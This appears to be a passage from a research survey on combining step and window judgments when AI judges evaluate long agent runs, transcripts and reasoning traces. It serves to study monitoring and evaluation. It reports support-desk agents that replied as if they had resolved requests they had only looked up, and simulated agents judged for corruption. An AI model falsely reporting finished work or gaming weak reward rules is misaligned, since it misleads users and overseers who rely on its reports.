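Labelling every step +1 would give a step accuracy of about 63%, estimated from the lengths and label shares of the four sets. Eight of the 20 judges scored below that. Gemini-3-Flash-Preview and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking gave +1 too often, and both had the most trouble with neutral steps. Some judges rejected correct steps because they imagined a constraint that wasn't in the task.

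On the longest quarter of runs in each set, step accuracy was 3.8 to 13.5 points lower, depending on the judge, and first-error accuracy was 10.8 to 21.7 points lower. Gemini-3-Flash-Preview did much better on these runs with thinking turned on.

Fan and colleagues conclude that finding the first error is particularly sensitive to run length. This is partly because their measure, like the any-failure rule, counts an error-free run as correctly judged only if the judge clears every step, which is harder in a longer run. The measure doesn't explain the lower step accuracy, so the judges do seem to label individual steps less accurately in long runs. Those runs may also come from harder tasks, so length may not be the only cause.

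### A projected false-fail rate for computer tasks

Wan and colleagues provide the figures needed to estimate how often the any-failure rule would reject sound runs. Their benchmark, CUAStepBench, has 278 runs by computer-use agents across 177 applications. Humans labeled every run and all 5,634 steps, about 20 per run. A step counts as wrong only if it harms the final result or if a later step uses its wrong result. A detour from which the agent recovers counts as correct. With these labels, the any-failure rule is a reasonable test of completion because most repaired mistakes are already labeled correct before the rule is applied.

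We can calculate each judge's false-alarm and miss rates from its precision and recall on wrong steps and the number of wrong steps, which is about 500. The last two columns apply the formula for independent errors to these rates, so the verdicts they show are projections, not measurements.

| Judge | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Projected false fails, 20 steps | Projected false fails, 50 steps |
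|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge-9B | 4.0% | 67% | 56% | 87% |
| CUAJudge with GPT-5-mini | 3.0% | 69% | 46% | 79% |
| CUAJudge with Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.6% | 87% | 12% | 26% |

SeekJudge-9B is a nine-billion-parameter model that Wan and colleagues trained for the task. CUAJudge is an earlier system. The last judge has few projected false fails only because it rarely flags anything.

The projections are probably too high. A judge's false alarms tend to cluster in certain runs. The false-alarm rates here also cover sound steps in both successful and failed runs. If false alarms are more common in failed runs, where sound steps occur alongside real errors, the rate in successful runs is lower than these combined rates.

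SeekJudge scores the whole run on seven scales, such as how much of the task the agent completed, and uses a small statistical model instead of the any-failure rule to turn these into one score. SeekJudge-9B rejected 19% of successful runs and accepted about 41% of failed ones. The second figure is an estimate based on its precision and the number of successful runs implied by other results on the benchmark. If each failed run had four wrong steps, roughly the average, and errors in the step judgments were independent, the any-failure rule would accept about 10% of failed runs. Wrong steps are less evenly spread than that, so the true figure would be higher. The any-failure rule would probably produce fewer false passes but many more false fails.

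Length is also a problem when a judge scores the whole run at once. Wan and colleagues took 123 cases that a judge could decide from one screenshot and always included that screenshot. As they added other screenshots from the same run, the F1 score of CUAJudge with Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 68 to 61. Precision fell from 56% to 45% while recall rose slightly, so the judge accepted more failed runs. Adding meaningless images of the same size didn't lower F1, which suggests that the drop came from competing content rather than the amount of input.

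### Reading the reply or checking every step

*trajectory-judge* tests whether a judge needs to see the steps. Its support desk has seven tools, and a fixed script handles each request correctly in six steps. The test creates each faulty run by inserting one known fault into a correct run, so every label is exact. Five judges each evaluated 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones, giving 2,000 verdicts.

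The outcome judge reads only the customer's request and the final reply, while the step judge reads the whole run and checks each step. Both use the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Each verdict covers a whole run, so the rates below are false-fail and false-pass rates.

| Judge | False fails | False passes |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome judge | 33.0% | 38.7% |
| Step judge | 0% | 14.3% |
| Majority of three step checks | 1.0% | 15.7% |
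| Step judge with an 8B model | 100% | 1.0% |
| Coded rules | 0% | 33.3% |

The outcome judge's raw flag rates overstate how well it detects faults. Four of the six fault types leave the reply unchanged, yet the judge flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type. It flagged the corresponding correct runs just as often because it was reading the same text, so its reasons for rejecting the faulty runs had nothing to do with the faults. To correct for this, the paper subtracts the share of corresponding correct runs that each judge flagged from the share of faulty runs it flagged. The difference is 16 percentage points for the outcome judge and 83 for the step judge.

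Some of the step judge's advantage comes from its instructions. When the same model saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, the difference on the four hidden fault types was 69 points. When it was told to check each step, the difference was 100 points.

The step judge also missed 82% of faults in which an invented promise was added to an otherwise correct reply, for example that the agent has cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the run. With three samples of the step judge, majority voting caught 16% of these faults. Rejecting the run if any sample flagged it caught 36%, while false fails rose from 1% to 2%. This any-flag rule was chosen after the votes were seen, so the gain needs to be tested on new data.

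The step judge reads the run in one pass and gives one verdict, so it doesn't combine separate step scores. It failed none of the 100 correct runs, but those runs were short and all followed one script. Even with that result, its true false-fail rate could still be as high as 3.6%. If that rate applied independently to each block of six steps, the judge would reject 46% of correct 100-step runs.

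The step judge did much worse when a model operated the support desk. The coded rules and an outcome check found faults in 13 of 60 runs. With the step-checking prompt, the judge flagged 6 of the 13 faulty runs and 4 of the other 47. With the outcome prompt, it flagged 11 of the 13 and 18 of the 47. Seeing the steps still reduced false fails considerably, but the judge now missed more than half of the faulty runs. These labels are less reliable than the others because the coded rules can't detect two of the fault types. In all seven faulty runs that the step judge passed, the agent looked up the order and then stopped, replying as if it had resolved the request.

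### Why agent systems choose different rules

**SeekJudge averages step scores.** When Wan and colleagues use their judge for reinforcement learning, the reward for a run is

$$R = S + \frac{2}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}s_k,$$

where $S$ is the score for the whole run, $N$ is the number of steps and each step score $s_k$ lies between −0.15 and 0.15. They average rather than sum so that an agent can't earn more simply by taking more steps.

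The length of a run still affects its reward. If a run reaches two milestones worth 0.15 each and its other steps score 0, the step term adds 0.06 to the reward in a 10-step run and 0.03 in a 20-step run. A wrong action scores −0.15, so one in a 20-step run lowers the reward by only 0.015. That may be acceptable for an ordinary mistake, but it is far too little for a forbidden action unless the score for the whole run also falls.

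For one model, adding the step term raised the success rate on held-out presentation-editing tasks from 33.6% to 38.8%. Repeated runs varied by about 2 points, so the improvement is plausible but not certain. Wan and colleagues didn't test a sum or a minimum. They also tried giving each step its own reward on top of the shared one. The effect ranged from a loss of 10.0 points to a gain of 10.3 across six settings.

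**A judge for data analysis gives partial credit for correctable errors.** Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, say a run's score is typically the sum or mean of its step scores. They found that judges trained for mathematics often gave very low scores to failures the agent later repaired, such as guessing a column name that didn't exist. Their judge, DataPRM, gives 1 to a correct step, 0.5 to a correctable error and 0 to an error that makes a solution unreachable.

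When steps can earn partial credit, the mean can give the same score to a run with correctable errors and a run with a fatal one, while the minimum separates them. Suppose one 10-step run has two correctable errors, each scoring 0.5, and another has one fatal error, scoring 0. If every other step scores 1, both runs have a mean of 0.90, but the minimum is 0.5 for the first and 0 for the second.

In best-of-N tests on DABStep, a set of 450 data-analysis tasks, adding the middle score slightly increased the number of tasks solved, by 2 with 4 candidates, 8 with 8 candidates and 5 with 16. For training, Qiu and colleagues average the step scores and give that average the same weight as the reward for the final result. If the judge's score for the last step disagrees with the actual result, they replace the score with the result.

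The middle score concerns only whether the agent can still solve the task. An agent that uploads private data to the wrong server might easily still finish its analysis, so a conduct check needs its own scale.

**A judge for scientific tool use treats failed code as wrong.** *Sci-PRM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also scores each step and combines the scores to choose among candidate runs. In its training data, a step is labeled 0 if its code crashes or takes more than 300 seconds, or if its search returns nothing, even if the error could be corrected. Any other step is labeled 1 only if enough continuations from that point reach the right answer.

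These labels mix two kinds of judgment. A crash gets 0 even if the agent would almost certainly fix it on the next step, whereas the label for a successful tool call depends on the chance of a right final answer. If step scores matched these labels, taking their minimum would penalise a repaired crash as heavily as a hopeless plan. Using the last score alone would avoid this if the final step showed that the repair had worked. The runs in this dataset average 4.8 steps, so they provide little evidence about long runs.

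**A system for software repair grades the finished run.** In *SWE-TRACE*, Han, Xie and colleagues (2026) train agents with a score $s$ between 0 and 1 for the complete run. A model first writes weighted criteria for each issue, such as which functions the agent should change, whether it repeats tests needlessly, and whether it stays within a reasonable number of steps. The score is the weighted sum of how well the run meets the criteria. Han and colleagues chose this design partly because their training data consists of comparisons between whole runs instead of labels for steps. The criteria can also penalise excessive length directly, without relying on the combining rule.

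The reward then puts test results first:

$$R = \begin{cases} (1-\gamma)\,s & \text{if the tests fail,} \\ \gamma + (1-\gamma)\,s & \text{if they pass,} \end{cases} \qquad \tfrac12 < \gamma < 1.$$

With $\gamma = 0.7$, failing runs receive at most 0.3 and passing runs at least 0.7, so a run that fails the tests always scores below one that passes them, however tidy its work.

This is a good way to stop process scores from overriding completion, but it gives conduct too little weight. An agent that passes the tests after deleting someone's data would receive a higher reward than one that fails harmlessly. Even among passing runs, breaking a prohibition with a weight of 0.2 in the criteria would change the reward by only 0.06. The same idea could protect against violations by placing runs that broke a prohibition in a separate group below all the others.

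Han and colleagues return to judging individual steps when they run the trained agent. The judge scores several possible next actions, and the agent carries out only the most promising ones. This method needs no rule for combining step scores, because each score covers the run up to and including the proposed action.

### Counting good steps or averaging them

Fan and colleagues directly compared two combining rules, the sum and the mean. For each GAIA question, a judge chose one of eight runs, using either the number of steps it had labelled +1 or their share of all steps. These equal the sum and the mean if a +1 step scores 1 and any other step scores 0. The table also shows "outcome only", which takes the first run that the judge predicts will succeed, and "outcome, then steps", which uses the step labels to choose among the runs predicted to succeed.

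| Judge | Number of good steps | Share of good steps | Outcome only | Outcome, then steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 | 41.5% | 47.2% | 37.7% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 45.3% | 49.1% | 35.9% | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.7% | 45.3% | 47.2% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 50.9% | 54.7% | 56.6% | 64.2% |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 49.1% | 54.7% | 56.6% | 58.5% |

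Choosing runs by their share of good steps worked better than choosing by the number of good steps with all five judges. A likely reason is that failed GAIA runs are almost twice as long as successful ones, so a long failed run can collect more good steps than a short successful one. The percentages all fit a test of 53 questions, which would make each gap only two to four questions. The judges also seem to have chosen from the same runs, so the five results aren't independent.

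Adding step labels to the outcome prediction increased the number of correct answers for every judge, by one to eight questions. The outcome-only method takes the first acceptable run and can't choose between acceptable runs. Any informative way of breaking ties might have helped, so the gain doesn't show that step labels are better than a graded score for the whole run. A majority vote over the answers got 49.1% right, and choosing runs by their share of good steps beat that with only two of the five judges.

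For one judge, changing what the labels meant had a larger effect than switching between the sum and the mean. When Fan and colleagues told the judges to assess each step independently, without carrying earlier errors forward, DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking fell from 64.2% to 50.9% using the combined method. Gemini fell from 58.5% to 52.8%, while DeepSeek-V3.2 without thinking rose from 49.1% to 52.8%. Carrying errors forward seems to help when the judge can reliably tell which later steps depend on the error.

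This comparison doesn't include the minimum, the last step or the any-failure rule, and best-of-eight can't measure false passes or false fails. Applying each rule to the benchmark's human labels would show how many errors the rule causes even with perfect step judgments. Repeating the test with the judges' labels, separately for short and long runs, would show how many errors the judges' mistakes add. Both tests would cover only completion, because the benchmark labels both factual mistakes and policy violations −1. Testing a rule for forbidden conduct would require separate labels for violations, including in runs that completed the task.

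## Windows of long texts: documents, transcripts and reasoning traces

Unlike steps, windows begin and end where the evaluator chooses, so the same transcript can be divided into 1, 20 or 100 windows. Under the any-failure rule, that choice can change the verdict.

A window can also leave out text the judge needs. In the support-desk example, a judge that sees only the refund can't determine whether the agent checked the customer's eligibility earlier. It will miss the runs that skipped the check if it treats the check as done, and flag sound runs whose check lies in an earlier window if it doesn't. Running the judge again doesn't help, because the error comes from missing text rather than chance. Overlapping windows help only if the check and the refund are close together, and overlapping them by half nearly doubles the number of judgments.

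### Choosing the number of windows

Suppose an evaluator cuts a 200,000-token transcript (a token is a word or part of a word) into equal windows, applies the any-failure rule, and wants to fail at most 5% of sound transcripts. If errors are independent, the length correction given earlier sets the highest false-alarm rate the judge can have on each window. The last column shows the gap needed between the average scores of sound and faulty windows, in standard deviations of normally distributed noise, for the judge to flag a single faulty window 80% of the time.

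| Windows | Tokens per window | Allowed false-alarm rate | Separation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | 5% | 2.5 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 0.26% | 3.6 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 0.05% | 4.1 |

Going from 20 windows to 100 helps only if the smaller windows make a fault stand out by at least half a standard deviation more. With a single window, a fault needs to stand out the least, but one bad sentence in 200,000 tokens may also be the hardest to notice.

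The limit for small windows may be easier to meet than it looks, because each window contains less text to misread. If false alarms occur at a constant rate per token, five small windows produce as many as one large window covering the same text, so splitting the text doesn't change the false-fail rate. The number of windows does matter if each call adds some risk of a false alarm regardless of length, for example because a judge told to look for faults sometimes reports one whatever it reads.

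Let the false-alarm rate for a window of $w$ tokens be $a_0 + cw$. A sound transcript of $L$ tokens in $n$ windows then produces, on average,

$$n\left(a_0 + c\,\frac{L}{n}\right) = n a_0 + cL$$

false alarms, and only the first term grows with $n$. If $a_0$ is 0.1% and $c$ is 0.01% per thousand tokens, the rule fails 3.9% of sound transcripts with 20 windows and 11.3% with 100. An evaluator could estimate both parts by running the judge on the same sound transcripts at two window sizes.

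### Longer windows and missed errors

Domhan and Zhu (2025), in *Same evaluation, more tokens*, tested whether judges find the same errors when they read more text at once. GPT-4o and two Claude 3.5 models marked errors in machine translations, reading one short segment (103 tokens on average), one document (507 tokens) or five documents (2,713 tokens) at a time. The translations were the same each time, but the judges marked far fewer errors in the longer inputs. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o also became worse at ranking translation systems.

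Judges may lose accuracy on long inputs partly because chat models rarely write long replies. In a sample of ordinary conversations, 99% of replies had fewer than 516 tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error list for a whole document averaged about 300 tokens, while its lists for the separate segments added up to about 1,000. A judge that gives only a pass or fail for each window might therefore lose less accuracy as inputs get longer.

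Under the any-failure rule, one marked error rejects a document, so this drop matters most when a document has few errors. Domhan and Zhu measured how many errors the judges marked but did not measure how many faulty documents they would have passed.

The most effective prompt tested gave the judge the full source and translation but had it evaluate one sentence at a time. Error counts became much steadier, especially for GPT-4o, and on long inputs the marked passages matched human annotations better. Like the chunked proof checks, this method lets the judge read the context around the window it is judging.

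But if sentences average 25 tokens, judging each one in a 200,000-token transcript takes 8,000 judgments, and the 5% limit allows a false-alarm rate of only 0.0006% on each. Showing the whole transcript but asking about 10,000 tokens at a time would take only 20 judgments. Domhan and Zhu also note that their sentence-level prompt can't penalise a translation for omitting an entire sentence. They recommend fine-tuning where possible, since training GPT-4o on examples of all three lengths also made its error counts steadier.

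Larger windows don't make every model more lenient. In *Splitting Documents at Lower Cost* (2026), models had to mark where one document ends and the next begins in a stream of pages. With large windows, GPT-5.4-mini marked too few boundaries, while Claude and Gemini marked too many. Finding boundaries is a different task from finding faults, but this result is a reason to test each judge at the window size it will use. GPT-5.4-mini's output stayed correctly formatted as its accuracy fell, so a format check would not have revealed the problem.

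### "Is it supported anywhere?" and "Is anything wrong?"

Programs that check summaries against their sources have combined scores in this way for years, and they have to answer two different questions. The first is whether a claim in the summary has support *anywhere* in the source. One supporting passage is enough, so the right rule is the maximum. The second is whether *anything* in the summary lacks support. One unsupported claim is enough, so the right rule is the minimum. If $E_{ij}$ is the degree to which source passage $i$ supports claim $j$, the score for the summary is

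$$\min_j \max_i E_{ij}.$$

Taking the minimum over the source instead would require every passage to support every claim.

*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) uses the maximum for the first question but the mean for the second. It splits the source and the summary into sentences, then scores every source-summary pair with a natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. In one example, the best scores for three summary sentences are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the mean is 0.67 and the minimum is 0.04. When given the whole source and summary at once, the same kind of model assigned a probability of 0.91 that the summary followed.

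They tested all nine combinations of minimum, mean and maximum on six sets of news summaries. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the checker's accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones, so guessing scores 50%.

| Rule over source sentences | Minimum over summary | Mean over summary | Maximum over summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 53.1% | 55.7% | 57.4% |
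| Mean | 60.5% | 62.8% | 62.0% |
| Maximum | 68.8% | 72.1% | 69.1% |

The results for the source fit the logic. With the mean over the summary, the maximum over the source scored 16 points higher than the minimum. The results for the summary don't fit it, because the minimum scored 3.3 points lower than the mean and slightly lower than even the maximum, which uses only the best-supported sentence.

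A likely reason for the mean's advantage is that the summaries were short, usually three sentences or fewer. At that length, averaging hardly diluted a bad sentence and could reduce some of the NLI model's noise. For a one-sentence summary, all three rules give the same score. The mean's advantage may not extend to long summaries, where averaging dilutes a single fault much more.

Taking the maximum over source windows causes more false passes as the source gets longer, which is the opposite of the weakness of taking the minimum over claims. If the checker has an independent 1% chance of finding false support in each irrelevant window, an unsupported claim passes 63% of the time when the source has 100 windows.

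Because the maximum is sensitive to outliers, Laban and colleagues built a second version of their checker that replaces it with a small trained layer. This layer uses the distribution of scores across all source sentences. The change raised overall balanced accuracy from 72.1% to 74.4%, but accuracy on one of the six datasets fell from 70.4% to 64.7%.

They also varied the size of the source windows. The next table shows results for the maximum-then-mean version, which checked each summary sentence separately. It covers two NLI models, one trained on the MNLI dataset and the other on both MNLI and VitaminC.

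| Source window | MNLI | MNLI and VitaminC |
|---|---|---|
| Whole document | 57.4% | 73.1% |
| Paragraph | 65.2% | 72.6% |
| Two sentences | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| One sentence | 70.3% | 72.1% |

Small windows greatly helped the first model but not the second. A window can also be too small. When the checker compared the whole summary with single source sentences, accuracy fell to 58.7% for the first model and 68.4% for the second, because one source sentence rarely supports an entire summary.

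AlignScore, a later checker, keeps the same rules but uses larger windows. It splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens, takes each summary sentence's highest score across the chunks, and averages those scores (*Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, 2024).

More recent work on long documents still combines scores this way. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, tested six metrics, including AlignScore and both versions of SummaC, on science fiction stories, legal judgments and computer science papers. Their system retrieves the source sentences most similar to each summary sentence and adds the neighbouring sentences to form snippets. It then takes the highest snippet score for each summary sentence and averages these scores over the summary. Retrieval keeps the number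 of source windows fixed, so a longer source doesn't add chances for false support. However, the checker can't use evidence that retrieval misses.

Wider snippets made scores more stable in some subjects but not all. The metrics were less reliable for claims that resembled many parts of the source. Mujahid and colleagues cite Zhong and Litman, who found that weighting all sentences equally can be a poor choice for long documents.

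In one test, the researchers inserted an unrelated sentence from the source into the summary, which shouldn't change how consistent the summary is. But when scores are averaged, the added sentence can hide a false claim, just as padding hides a faulty step.

### The weakest stretch of a reasoning trace

Window scores can also measure a model's confidence in its own reasoning. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepConf, a method that uses these scores to choose among many reasoning traces for the same problem. DeepConf calculates the scores without a judge, from the probabilities that the model assigned to possible next tokens as it wrote.

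The confidence at token $i$ is

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_i(j),$$

where the sum covers the $k$ most probable tokens. If the model is sure of the next token, the other candidates have tiny probabilities with very negative logarithms, so $C_i$ is high. DeepConf averages these values over overlapping windows, usually of 2,048 tokens, and compares several ways of turning the result into one score per trace. The "tail" uses only the last part of the trace.

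In the main comparison, the system chose each answer by a vote over 512 traces, weighting each vote by the trace's score. It either kept all the traces or first discarded the lowest-scoring ones. The table gives average accuracy over 23 combinations of model and dataset. An unweighted majority vote averaged 83.0%.

| Trace score | All traces | Top 90% | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over the trace | 83.0% | 83.1% | 83.9% |
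| Lowest window | 83.0% | 83.1% | 84.4% |
| Mean of the lowest tenth of windows | 83.0% | 82.6% | 84.0% |
| Tail, last 2,048 tokens | 83.2% | 83.3% | 84.5% |
| Tail, last 10% of tokens | 83.1% | 83.4% | 84.6% |
| First 10% of tokens | 83.0% | 82.9% | 81.9% |

The choice of rule made almost no difference until the system discarded most of the traces. Even then, all the rules were within 0.7 points of each other, except the one based on the beginning of the trace.

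The lowest window's half-point lead over the mean depends on one combination of model and benchmark. On HMMT 2025, a 30-problem mathematics competition, keeping the top tenth of traces from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave 92.0% accuracy when ranking by the lowest window and 80.3% when ranking by the mean. Without that result, both rules average 84.1%. With DeepSeek-8B on the same competition, the mean did better, at 84.3% against 79.0%.

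Larger windows worked slightly better for the lowest-window rule. With the top tenth of traces, accuracy was 83.5% for windows of 512 tokens, 84.0% for about 1,000 and 84.4% for about 2,000. This is likely because averages over short windows are noisier, so the lowest one reflects chance more often. But in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), DeepConf's lowest-tenth score first became worse at separating right from wrong traces as the windows grew, then improved.

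The lowest-window rule can reject a trace before the model finishes writing it, as soon as one window falls below the threshold, because later windows can't raise the minimum. Fu and colleagues generate 16 complete traces for each problem to set the threshold, then stop any new trace that falls below it. With the stricter threshold, this reduced generated tokens by 44–85% on four competitions with three models. Compared with majority voting, the change in accuracy ranged from −0.9 to +7.8 points. Part of the saving came from ending the process once the votes strongly agreed.

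These results provide little evidence about how to accept or reject a single trajectory. GPT-OSS-120B solved AIME 2025 problems in 91.8% of its individual traces, and keeping only the top tenth by tail confidence raised the accuracy of the voted answer to 99.9%. Because the filter kept only a tenth of the traces, it discarded at least 89% of the correct ones. That false-fail rate doesn't harm the vote, since about 50 of the 512 traces remain, but it would be unacceptable if each trace were a separate piece of work.

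Filtering traces by confidence can also lower accuracy. With Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, filtering by the lowest-confidence window lowered accuracy from 82.6% to 77.9%. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to wrong traces with high confidence. Low confidence in a window may mean that the model detected a mistake there, and a trace with an undetected mistake may have no low-confidence window.

### Transcripts under the any-failure rule

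S P and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, applied the any-failure rule to long transcripts. They simulated governments in which agents played institutions such as a treasury or parliament, under three templates (communist, socialist and federal). Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged 28,112 transcript segments of roughly equal length for corruption. A run failed if at least one segment met the thresholds for severity, confidence and a weighted score.

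The thresholds and categories used to judge segments strongly affected the verdicts for whole runs. With GPT-5-mini in the federal simulation, 9 of 12 runs failed under the broadest definition. Counting only eight core categories, such as bribery and fraud, reduced this to 5, and also requiring high severity reduced it to 2. All 30 runs with Qwen3.5-4B failed under every definition, so the any-failure rule couldn't show whether some were worse than others, though a count of flagged segments might have.

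To check the judge, at least three people labelled each of 200 randomly chosen segments. Of the segments the judge flagged as corrupt, 82% were corrupt according to the majority, and the judge found 74% of the corrupt segments. S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the reported corruption rates are probably slightly too low.

That is reasonable for segments but doesn't follow for runs. If all the segments come from the 180 runs in the main results, each run has about 156. If a judge misses 26% of corrupt segments and its misses are independent, it will pass a run with three corrupt segments less than 2% of the time. But a false-alarm rate of only 0.2% per segment would fail 27% of sound runs. A judge can therefore report too few corrupt segments and too many corrupt runs.

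The false-alarm rate is unclear. It can't be calculated from the 82% figure without knowing what share of segments are corrupt, and the human check covered the judge's basic yes-or-no flag, not the stricter thresholds used for runs. Only 1 of 10 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the socialist simulation failed under the broadest definition, which suggests that the rate can be low. If the 156 segments in each run were independent, a 10% failure rate would mean flagging only 0.07% of segments. But ten runs are too few for a firm estimate, and a higher false-alarm rate could produce the same result if the false alarms were clustered.

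S P and Kumaraguru preferred verdicts on runs to the share of flagged segments, because that share depends on where the segments begin and end. They acknowledge that these verdicts still depend on the length of the run and the amount of text, which differed between conditions. Part of a difference between two simulated governments could therefore come from the number of segments judged.

None of these studies measured how a judge's false-fail rate on the same transcripts changes with the number of windows. None compared the any-failure rule with the mean or an "at least $k$ failures" rule on a language model's verdicts about transcript windows. The false-fail rates for 20 and 100 windows are therefore calculations from assumed error rates. A direct test would split transcripts with known overall labels into windows of several sizes, run one judge on them, and record the false passes and false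 fails under each rule.
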